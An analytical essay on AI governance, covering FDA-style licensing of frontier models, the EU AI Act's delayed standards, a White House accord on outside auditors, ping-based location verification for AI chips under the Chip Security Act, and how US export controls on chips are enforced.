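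The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power*, his 2010 history of the FDA, that the agency's influence rests on its reputation as well as its legal powers. Drug companies plan their trials years ahead to satisfy its reviewers, because they believe the reviewers will reject weak evidence. The FDA earned that reputation over decades, partly by keeping thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market. Congress could pass a statute giving a new AI agency the same power to keep products off the market, but companies would still have to learn whether the agency would use it.

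Drug approval also relies on features of medicines that general-purpose AI models lack. A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, whereas developers can update an AI model, so an AI agency would have to decide which updates need a new licence. A drug has a stated use, so reviewers know what to test it for. Guha and colleagues note that researchers call general-purpose models "taskless", because nobody knows all their uses when they are built.

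The third difference is what a trial can measure. Drug trials count outcomes among patients, but the worst AI harms might come from a single user. If 3,000 people try a model and none of them misuses it, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people). Among 100 million users, that would be 100,000 people. Evaluators therefore test models for dangerous abilities directly, but they have no agreed standard for how much danger a given result represents.

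The FDA has already dealt with part of the problem in its regulation of medical devices. By August 2024 it had authorised 950 that use AI. It now lets a company describe certain future updates in advance, so that one approval covers them, but this doesn't include using the device on a different group of patients. The total can mislead because most of these devices reached the market by being similar enough to one already on sale, which takes much less evidence than a new drug does. They also do narrow jobs, such as finding signs of a stroke in a scan.

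A regulator's funding also affects its work. Between 1986 and 1992 the FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review a drug application. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees and spend them on reviewers, and by 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months. Researchers found that part of the gain in speed may have come from accepting weaker evidence. An AI agency could also charge fees, but it would then depend on money from the few companies it licensed.

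Defenders of licensing accept much of this. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, lists three urgent priorities and four further steps that governments should seriously pursue before they apply approval to these models. The timing is realistic, since Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of the article by Guha and colleagues, estimates that establishing a dedicated agency and its criteria would take months, if not years.

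Defenders can also reply that frontier licensing would cover few applicants. The objection that an agency would have to review thousands of models applies mainly to a low threshold, not to one that only a few companies cross. A high threshold also answers part of the worry about competition. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.1 billion to bring a new drug to market, and fear that licensing would shut out smaller AI developers. But companies at the frontier already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, so a licence limited to them would add proportionately less to their costs. The worry becomes serious if cheaper training lets small firms build models with dangerous abilities, because the agency would then have to license those firms too or exempt them.

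The remaining disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. Licensing would require a company to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, whereas without licensing a government has to show that the model is dangerous before it can stop the release. This shift is the main attraction of the FDA model, but it works well only if good evidence of safety is obtainable. With today's tests, an honest agency would have to refuse nearly everything or approve models on evidence it knew was weak. People who think a catastrophe is likely may prefer refusal, while others will see it as effectively a ban.

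An American licensing agency also lacks political support for now. In June 2026, an executive order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share models with federal evaluators and specified that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a different approach, an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared the body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. But FINRA can fine and expel its members because federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. If the AI body were voluntary, a company that disliked its findings could leave.

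### Europe's deadline and the missing standards

The EU's AI Act is the clearest test so far of whether lawmakers listen to people who know how institutions work. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, are broad. For example, the data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The Act leaves the detail to technical standards. If a company follows a standard that the EU has recognised, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding duty. The EU has regulated toys and machinery this way since the 1980s.

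In May 2023, the European Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies with members in 34 countries, to write the AI standards by April 2025. The main high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The standards bodies missed their deadline, and it became clear that companies wouldn't have a full set of standards in time to use it.

Companies could still have tried to comply by interpreting the Act themselves, but they couldn't have known how much checking was enough, and national authorities would have had no common way to judge compliance. Some makers of biometric systems would also have had to pay an outside body to assess them, because the Act lets them assess themselves only if they apply recognised standards or official substitutes. Guha and colleagues overstate the requirement for third-party assessment when they describe it as applying to high-risk systems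 in general, since companies assess themselves in most categories.

Several people had warned about the standards. In July 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies, which had little experience with fundamental rights. Researchers who followed the standards process later warned about timing. In January 2023 Hadrien Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment, published "The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist". That April, Clément Perarnaud of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told lawmakers to "mind the standards gap". Both wrote before the Commission formally requested the standards, and more than a year before the Act won final approval.

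Making these warnings required knowing that researchers hadn't settled how to measure things like bias, and that standards committees work by consensus. Neither warning depended on a breakthrough in machine learning to come true. Guha and colleagues later illustrated how long developing and adopting standards can take. American agencies began researching automated fingerprint matching in 1967, published a standard on fingerprint ridges in 1986, and did not take ten fingerprints from visitors at all US airports until 2008. An international committee had been working on AI standards since 2017. Keeping one engineer in such meetings can cost a company more than $300,000 a year, which limits who takes part.

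The EU had a closer precedent in its own 2017 law on medical devices, which required many products to get new certificates from approved outside bodies. There were too few of these bodies to do the work, so in March 2023, while the AI Act was still being negotiated, the EU extended the deadlines for existing devices to 2027 and 2028. An official who had worked on medical devices would have had good reason to ask what would happen if the AI standards were late, and to suggest counting compliance deadlines from the date the standards were published.

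The EU postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main deadline. Systems used in areas such as hiring and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025 and gave the missing standards as a main reason. But companies had lobbied for a delay, and some governments wanted lighter rules anyway, so the missing standards alone don't explain the postponement.

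Because of the delay, companies that prepared early spent money sooner than they needed to, and people rejected by hiring software will wait longer for the Act's protections. The new deadlines are also fixed dates, so the EU is again relying on the standards being ready in time. If they aren't, the Commission can write "common specifications" to stand in for them, though it would need much of the same expertise to do so.

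Authorities in the member states mostly enforce the high-risk duties, while the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, mainly supervises general-purpose models. Critics who say that the AI Office lacks the staff to enforce the high-risk duties are therefore often looking at the wrong body. The Commission said in May 2024 that the office would employ more than 140 people, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists. Member states had to name their enforcement authorities by August 2025, and many missed the date. A well-staffed AI Office would not by itself give a rejected job applicant an authority to complain to in their own country.

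### Hiring outside auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026 the White House published its Accord on Super Intelligence, where "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Six companies signed it, namely Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The Accord's commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight are voluntary and at first had no dates.

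*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to some of these. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the technical controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

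A company can hire an auditor by signing a contract, so all six companies should be able to meet the first deadline. But the auditors will arrive a month before the standards are due, which is an odd order. Each company will also set its own standards. Cybersecurity auditors often work this way, checking whether a company follows the controls it has set for itself. Guha and colleagues see an advantage in this, since such audits adapt easily when technology changes. But an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak standard.

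It is much less clear whether enough qualified auditors exist. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a search for evaluators whom all sides will trust, and notes that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Training more auditors would not solve that problem, because they would use the same inadequate tests.

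Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who audits the auditors and calls the Accord's gap a "giant loophole" (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Her question is still a good one, because someone has to decide who is qualified before anyone can count the qualified auditors.

Six companies may need only a few dozen specialists between them, so a shortage wouldn't necessarily stop the Accord. A shortage would matter more if audits became compulsory for many developers. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. A small market also threatens auditors' independence, because an auditor with only six possible clients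 can't easily afford to lose one.

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Auditing AI models is also harder than measuring pollution. Still, the experiment suggests that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, as they usually do, is a poor way to get honest reports.

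Supporters of AI audits often point to financial accounting instead. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, for example, expects AI auditors to act like accounting firms. Accounting took decades to become a profession, and self-regulation did not stop Enron's auditor from approving misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. In 2022 the board inspected more than 200 firms, reviewed over 800 audits and expected to find deficiencies in 40% of them. Research suggests that its inspections have improved audits. No comparable body will be there to inspect the Accord's six auditors when they start work.

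## Chip-based controls and the engineers' objections

Compute governance, the practice of governing AI through its chips and data centers, has become the standard example of a proposal that starts from how the technology works. Chips are easier to supervise than an AI system's abilities because they are physical objects with serial numbers and leading developers need a great many of them. Auditors can't count abilities and have to judge them using tests that nobody fully trusts.

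### Why chips looked like the right place to start

Girish Sastry and eighteen colleagues, including machine learning researchers, lawyers and an economist, argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. It is detectable because a large training run needs buildings full of hardware that draws a lot of power. It is excludable because a government can keep chips from someone, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and engineers can work out how many operations they perform. The chips also come from few firms. Nvidia designed most of them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricated nearly all the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands was the only company selling the machines that print their finest features.

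Yonadav Shavit had already described how inspectors could use chips to enforce a rule on training, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would pick some chips and check their fingerprints against the record. If a company used 1% of its chips for an undeclared run, inspectors would need to check only 300 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But inspectors can only pick from chips they know about, so the scheme also needs a reliable register of where the chips are.

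Some of these premises are weaker than they were. Engineers can still count operations, but the count predicts a model's abilities less well than it did. Large sites are still easy to spot, but that would be less useful if developers learned to split training runs among small ones. Exclusion has a larger gap, because a company that can't buy a chip can often rent one in another country over the internet. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules to close this gap, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

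The supply chain is also a little less concentrated. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes Chinese efforts to triple AI chip output within a year, though it puts Chinese firms far behind American ones in quality and scale. Google and Amazon now design AI chips too, but TSMC fabricates them, so the premise that fabrication is concentrated has held up better than the premise that design is.

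Most of these changes matter more for rules on training than for export bans. Officials who enforce an export ban need to know whether a chip has ended up in a forbidden country, not what a model can do. Location verification is meant to help them find out where a chip is.

### How a chip can show where it is

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate a chip, because the signals don't get through data center walls and people can easily fake them. The main alternative is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares several methods and examines this one in detail. It works like this:

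1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has not used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature against the public key that the manufacturer has on file for that chip. Only the secret key could have produced the signature, and because the number is new, the reply can't be an old recording.
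4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply. The signal can't have travelled farther than its speed allows, and this caps the distance to the chip.

Suppose a company has told American officials that a chip is in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur sends the chip a message and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip is at most about 2,000 km and the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the limit would be 1,500 km, which would still rule out China but not Singapore or much of Indonesia.

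The limit has to be much tighter near the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from it, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds. Signing also takes time, and if the chip needs 5 milliseconds to sign, the radius grows by 500 km.

Anything that slows the reply, such as a busy network, a roundabout cable route or an owner who holds the message back, makes the chip look farther away than it is. Nothing can make it look nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close to the server, while a slow reply is only weak evidence of where it is. The check can confirm that a chip is near Kuala Lumpur, but a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Shenzhen.

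More precisely, the check proves that whatever holds the chip's key was within a certain distance of the server when it replied. It doesn't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company renting it remotely would go unnoticed. It also can't reliably distinguish neighboring data centers. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), a Georgetown University research center puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports mandatory checks, says about 50 miles. Signals cover these distances and back in roughly 0.3 and 0.8 milliseconds, so both figures assume a server near the data center and a good connection to it.

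Officials also have to decide how to handle chips that don't respond to a check. If a million chips were abroad and 1% failed the check for innocent reasons, such as a power cut or a repair, officials would have 10,000 failures to explain. Many of those chips would probably be in the same few buildings, which would make the work more manageable. But a failed check is only a reason to investigate, and investigating requires staff with the time to do it.

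Transformer reports that engineers successfully demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, using ordinary Google cloud servers as the landmarks. Nvidia's own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data center chips, and the company describes it as a way to verify their location for American export rules. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reports that, while Nvidia was developing such software, one of its officials said it would estimate location from the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. This evidence gives good reason to believe that the check works when the owner cooperates, but it does not include tests against a smuggler.

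### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would make this kind of check a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces the House version as introduced. The sponsors have since changed the bill a great deal. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would add a new version to the annual defence bill.

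| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment, following a report to Congress at 210 days |
| What exporters must provide | Location verification | Reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination |
| Methods | Any "feasible and appropriate" technique | The same, with a choice among inspections, attestations, signals and others |
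| Physical changes to chips | Possible | No mandate for location checks that need them |
| Later additions | Commerce must require any extra mechanism it finds appropriate | Commerce may require improvements |

Several of the changes first appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025), which extended the deadline to one year and added the choice of methods. An exporter can arrange regular inspections of the site where the chips are, or rely on an attestation, a formal statement by an American company (or another body that Commerce trusts) that all the chips are accounted for. It can also use the signal-based check, which the bill calls "ping-based location verification", or another method that Commerce accepts.

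Commerce could therefore apply the amended law without any pings. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, has said that every exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The June text doesn't guarantee this. Rehman (2026) also points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but finding this problem took only a careful reading of the bill.

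Both versions limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect, the opposite of Congress's technology-forcing approach to catalytic converters. If pings weren't feasible on that day, Commerce would have to use inspections or attestations instead. This considerably weakens the Semiconductor Industry Association's March 2026 complaint that the tracking mandates are "potentially infeasible", which Newsroom America reported in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

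It also means that a technique engineers perfect six months later has to wait for the second stage. Commerce would have two years to assess possible improvements and up to two more to require them, so a better check might not become compulsory until four years after enactment.

Critics of the original 180-day deadline argued that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Supporters cited an IAPS estimate that the necessary software could be ready in as little as six months. Both can be right because they are about different mechanisms. The June text removes most of the conflict by not requiring physical changes for location checks. The longer deadline is still sensible because Commerce also has to write a rule, and the June schedule leaves only 95 days between the proposed rule and the final one.

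The reporting duty changed in a way that suits the technique better. Under the 2025 text, a licensed exporter had to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place. A delay check rarely supplies that, because a slow reply has many innocent explanations. The later versions cover cases where a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has stayed where it should, and they allow reasonable time for repairs. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, required the final rule to include this duty, but in June the duty became optional.

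That committee approved the bill 42 to 0, as Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act into the defence bill, according to Faisal, but had not yet released the final text. Anyone assessing the law will have to check that text for all of these clauses.

### New weaknesses in the chips

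How serious the security objections are depends largely on the mechanism, and a location ping is one of the mildest. In January 2024 RAND, a research organisation, proposed stronger mechanisms, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group, describes in its case against the Act. Under "offline licensing", a chip could do only a certain amount of processing before its owner had to renew a licence. Under a "fixed set", a chip could communicate with only a limited number or type of other chips, making it harder to join thousands of them into a supercomputer. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed similar mechanisms the same month. All of these let someone other than the owner restrict what the chip does, and an attacker who gained control of them could do the same.

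The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears an attack that disables chips in hospitals or critical infrastructure, since customers in the US and allied countries buy the same hardware. This was a reasonable worry about the original bill, which ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips and obliged Commerce to require any that it found appropriate. It applies less to a ping, which reads none of the data the chip is processing and cannot switch the chip off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that an owner could install the check as a software update, keep control of it, and run it over the secure channels that already manage large fleets of chips. The check still adds code, and attackers would put a lot of effort into finding a mistake in software that runs on every exported chip.

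The Action Fund goes too far when it adds that the Act "prohibits" such vulnerabilities. The clause it relies on provides only that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a kill switch. A lawyer would notice that this doesn't forbid the Secretary to require one. Chip companies that want certainty should ask for an outright ban.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The National Security Agency developed this encryption device in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The Center wrongly describes the flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access through the back door. The case is therefore better evidence that owners will evade a control than that intruders will exploit it.

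### Keys that someone might steal

Evasion is the more serious problem for location checks, because a check locates whatever device holds the chip's key. If someone extracted the key, a correct reply would no longer show where the chip was. Smugglers have unlimited physical access to the chip, which is among the hardest conditions to defend against. Academic researchers extracted comparable keys from Intel processors in 2018 and 2025. The CNAS report held that current AI chips already had much of the functionality needed for on-chip governance, but that companies would have to harden it against determined attackers.

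Defenders of the check can reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. Each chip has its own key, so a hardware attacker has to break each one separately, and the manufacturer can stop trusting any key it learns was stolen. If extracting a key cost more than the extra profit on a smuggled chip, most smugglers wouldn't bother. A flaw in the shared software would be much worse, because the same attack might work on thousands of chips at once. Without a public test by skilled attackers, nobody outside the companies can say how likely such a flaw is. For now, it is reasonable to expect the check to catch ordinary smugglers, but there is less reason to think it would stop a well-funded government.

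### Chips already sold

Nobody can add a new physical part to a chip in a foreign data center, but the owner can sometimes install new software. It is unclear how old a chip can be for this to work. Nvidia supports the signed reports that Fleet Intelligence uses only on its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News. Yet the demonstration that Transformer describes used the older H100, and James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, which also funds Transformer's publisher, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the key that tracking needs. So the H100 seems to be excluded because Nvidia has chosen not to support it, while even older chips may lack the necessary features.

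The Act covers chips only when someone exports them or transfers them abroad, so it wouldn't apply to an owner who keeps an old chip where it is. And people who have already smuggled chips won't install an update that reveals them.

This gap shrinks with time. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, chips sold before the rule would make up only an eighth of it after three years. They would matter for longer in China, where they would be a larger part of the stock. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also rightly mentions that if researchers find a flaw in the check, older chips that no longer receive updates will keep it.

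### Speed and cost

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also argues that security mechanisms would need extra components and power, and would slow chips down. That could be true of a mechanism that monitors everything a chip does, but a ping takes very little. If a chip spent 10 milliseconds answering one challenge an hour, it would lose about one part in 360,000 of its working time. Engineers in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* warn of huge costs and shorter battery life. They are partly discussing portable devices that find their position from nearby Wi-Fi, and may well be right about those, but data center chips don't run on batteries.

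Estimates of the direct cost are low. Transformer cites research from IAPS suggesting that the software update might cost less than $1 million, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each. For comparison, $12.5 million would buy about 420 H100s at $30,000 each. The demonstration on Google's servers suggests that companies could also use existing infrastructure. However, these estimates come from people who favour the policy, and they leave out the work of following up failed checks.

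The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would create work for ten more officials, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031, and that its mandates on companies would cost less than a legal threshold of $214 million. The mandate estimate covers only the cost of giving Commerce information on request. It doesn't show that location verification is cheap, because the law governing these estimates doesn't count conditions on an export licence as mandates, and so the chip security mechanisms are left out.

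### Customers' trust

Chip companies also worry that foreign customers will avoid hardware that reports its location to an American server. In 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with its H20 chip and claimed that American experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown features (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors. China wants its companies to buy domestic chips, which gives it a reason to make such accusations, but buyers elsewhere may still take them seriously.

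Engineers can answer part of this concern by showing customers that a ping reveals only a rough location and none of their data. Nvidia has released its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software as open source, so customers can read the code, but they still have to trust the chip.

Whether customers will be reassured is a question about markets, which skill in designing chips does little to answer. It depends partly on what else customers can buy, and Transformer's account suggests that Chinese suppliers can't yet offer an equal substitute. It also depends on what customers get in return. The June text calls for Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips that carry security mechanisms, which could make a check attractive to buyers who now struggle to get a licence. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American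 rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers. But he said his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that would help get approval.

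## Export-control practice and the enforcement of chip rules

A location check can show that a chip in Malaysia has stopped responding. Someone then has to visit the building, find out who bought the chip, and prove that the seller knew or should have suspected where it was going. In the United States most of this work falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, issues licences and investigates violations.

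### How export control works

BIS's Commerce Control List gives each sensitive product a classification number, which determines where a company can send it without a licence. The entry for AI chips uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The main threshold for control is 4,800.

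If a sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy. Reviewers consider the product, the buyer and the intended use, and often attach conditions to the licence. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and exporters need a licence to send them many American goods, even ordinary ones.

BIS then checks some buyers in person. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General describes pre-licence checks on prospective customers and post-shipment verifications of goods already delivered. The Chinese government has to agree to any visit in China. In October 2022 Matthew Axelrod, then Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, set a policy of restricting companies whose checks were repeatedly delayed. Kevin Kurland (2024), a senior BIS enforcement official, testified that in 2023 the bureau put 31 parties in China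 on its Unverified List for failing to schedule checks in time.

American export controls also cover some goods made entirely abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, they apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan if it is powerful enough and was made with American technology or machines. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such machines. The rule is hard to enforce because the factory has to know who its real customer is. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

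### What licensing and compliance work teaches

People who have worked on export controls know that the field's terms don't always mean what they mean in neighbouring fields, a difference a customs lawyer could easily miss. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, received a $252 million penalty for exporting equipment to a company on the Entity List. It had relied on "substantial transformation", the customs idea that enough work on a product in another country gives it a new origin. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* reports that BIS rejected the argument because the concept appears nowhere in the export regulations.

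The word "knowledge" is also easy to misread. Many export rules apply only if the seller knows that a forbidden use or user is involved, but the regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and officials can infer it from a seller's disregard of obvious facts. A seller who avoids asking questions may therefore still be covered. For this reason, compliance officers look for warning signs that a chip designer might miss, such as an order for 2,000 chips from a trading firm with three employees and no data center.

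Practitioners can also miss things that engineers see. The first chip controls, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia lowered the exchange speed, kept arithmetic performance largely unchanged, and legally sold the modified chips to China. The Republic of Agora (2025) quotes BIS's later conclusion that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS removed the exchange-speed test a year after introducing it.

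Kevin Wolf has worked on export controls both as a company's compliance attorney and as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration under President Obama. In *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, he called the recent controls novel because they respond to threats from particular countries. Traditional controls cover items that many governments have agreed to list, mostly because of their use in weapons. Allied export laws generally exist to carry out those shared lists, so an allied government may lack the legal power to copy an American rule aimed at China's AI industry, even if it wants to. Analysts who propose coordinating with allies often assume that allied governments have this power.

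### Officers, agents and slow licences

BIS's export control officers carried out more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, according to the findings of a House bill reproduced by Congress.wiki. As of 2025 the bureau had only 11 such officers abroad, which works out to about 130 checks per officer a year, many involving international travel. BIS processed more than 45,000 licence applications in 2024, so even if each check had concerned a different application, officers would have checked about 3% of them.

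Domestic agents are also busy. BIS (2025) told Congress that each agent had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads. If an agent divided a working year equally among them, each case or lead would get about five days. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily (*Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*, 2025) that most field offices had about 10 to 12 agents.

Jeffrey Kessler (2026), who heads BIS, testified in July 2026 that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the enforcement unit should be orders of magnitude larger. He was asking for money, but former officials and outside analysts agree that resources are short. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* gives the figures for the whole bureau.

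| | Recent figure | Requested for fiscal 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 | Kessler |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 | Kessler |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million | Kessler |
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million | Mondaq |

BIS asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026 but got $235 million. Axelrod, now at the law firm Gibson Dunn, pointed out in *Mixed Messaging* (2025) that the administration wanted aggressive enforcement while trying to cut costs. More money also takes time to become useful, and GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had no long-term plan for the workforce it needs.

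A proposal that requires a licence for every large chip sale will delay honest buyers, possibly for a long time, unless it also pays for reviewers. BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 and approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Early in 2025, officials told licensing officers to stop processing applications, and the pause lasted for months. Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, asked in a letter about reports that BIS had again stopped issuing timely licences (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

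Compliance advisers complain that the new money would go to the wrong place. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* finds nothing in BIS's budget statement about building up licensing, guidance or outreach. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise describes BIS as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. Law firms don't lose from this, since they sell the advice that BIS no longer gives, but their criticism is sensible because a company that misunderstands a rule can break it unintentionally, and an agent then has to spend time on the case.

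### Resale and the number of smuggled chips

In most chip smuggling, a company in a permitted country buys servers legally and resells them, often through several intermediaries, so no one has to break into a chip or forge its location. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, said in Export Compliance Daily (2022) that Chinese organisations could change shell companies within days or weeks, much faster than the government could add them to the Entity List.

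In September 2025, BIS tried to prevent this by extending the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. About six weeks later, after a trade truce with China, it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). An expert in corporate ownership could have judged whether the change would work, but not how long it would remain in force during trade negotiations.

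Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. CSIS cites analysts' estimates that more than 1 million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. This figure should be treated with caution because Nvidia designed its downgraded chips for legal sale in China, and estimates put those legal sales at around a million in 2024 alone. A 2025 CNAS report put the number of AI chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

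Criminal cases, if proven, give a firmer minimum for the amount of smuggling. BIS (2026) describes the indictment of three executives of the server maker Super Micro as the largest chip smuggling case ever, involving billions of dollars' worth of servers routed through Southeast Asia. At roughly $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, each billion dollars buys about 27,000 chips. But cases include only the smuggling that investigators found, and a rise in cases may reflect either more smuggling or more agents investigating it.

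### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the Biden administration's last big chip rule. It sorted countries into three tiers and tried to deal with resale by limiting how many chips most of the world could buy.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Japan, Germany and Britain | Few limits |
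| Middle | About 120, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | A cap for each country |
| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia and others | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

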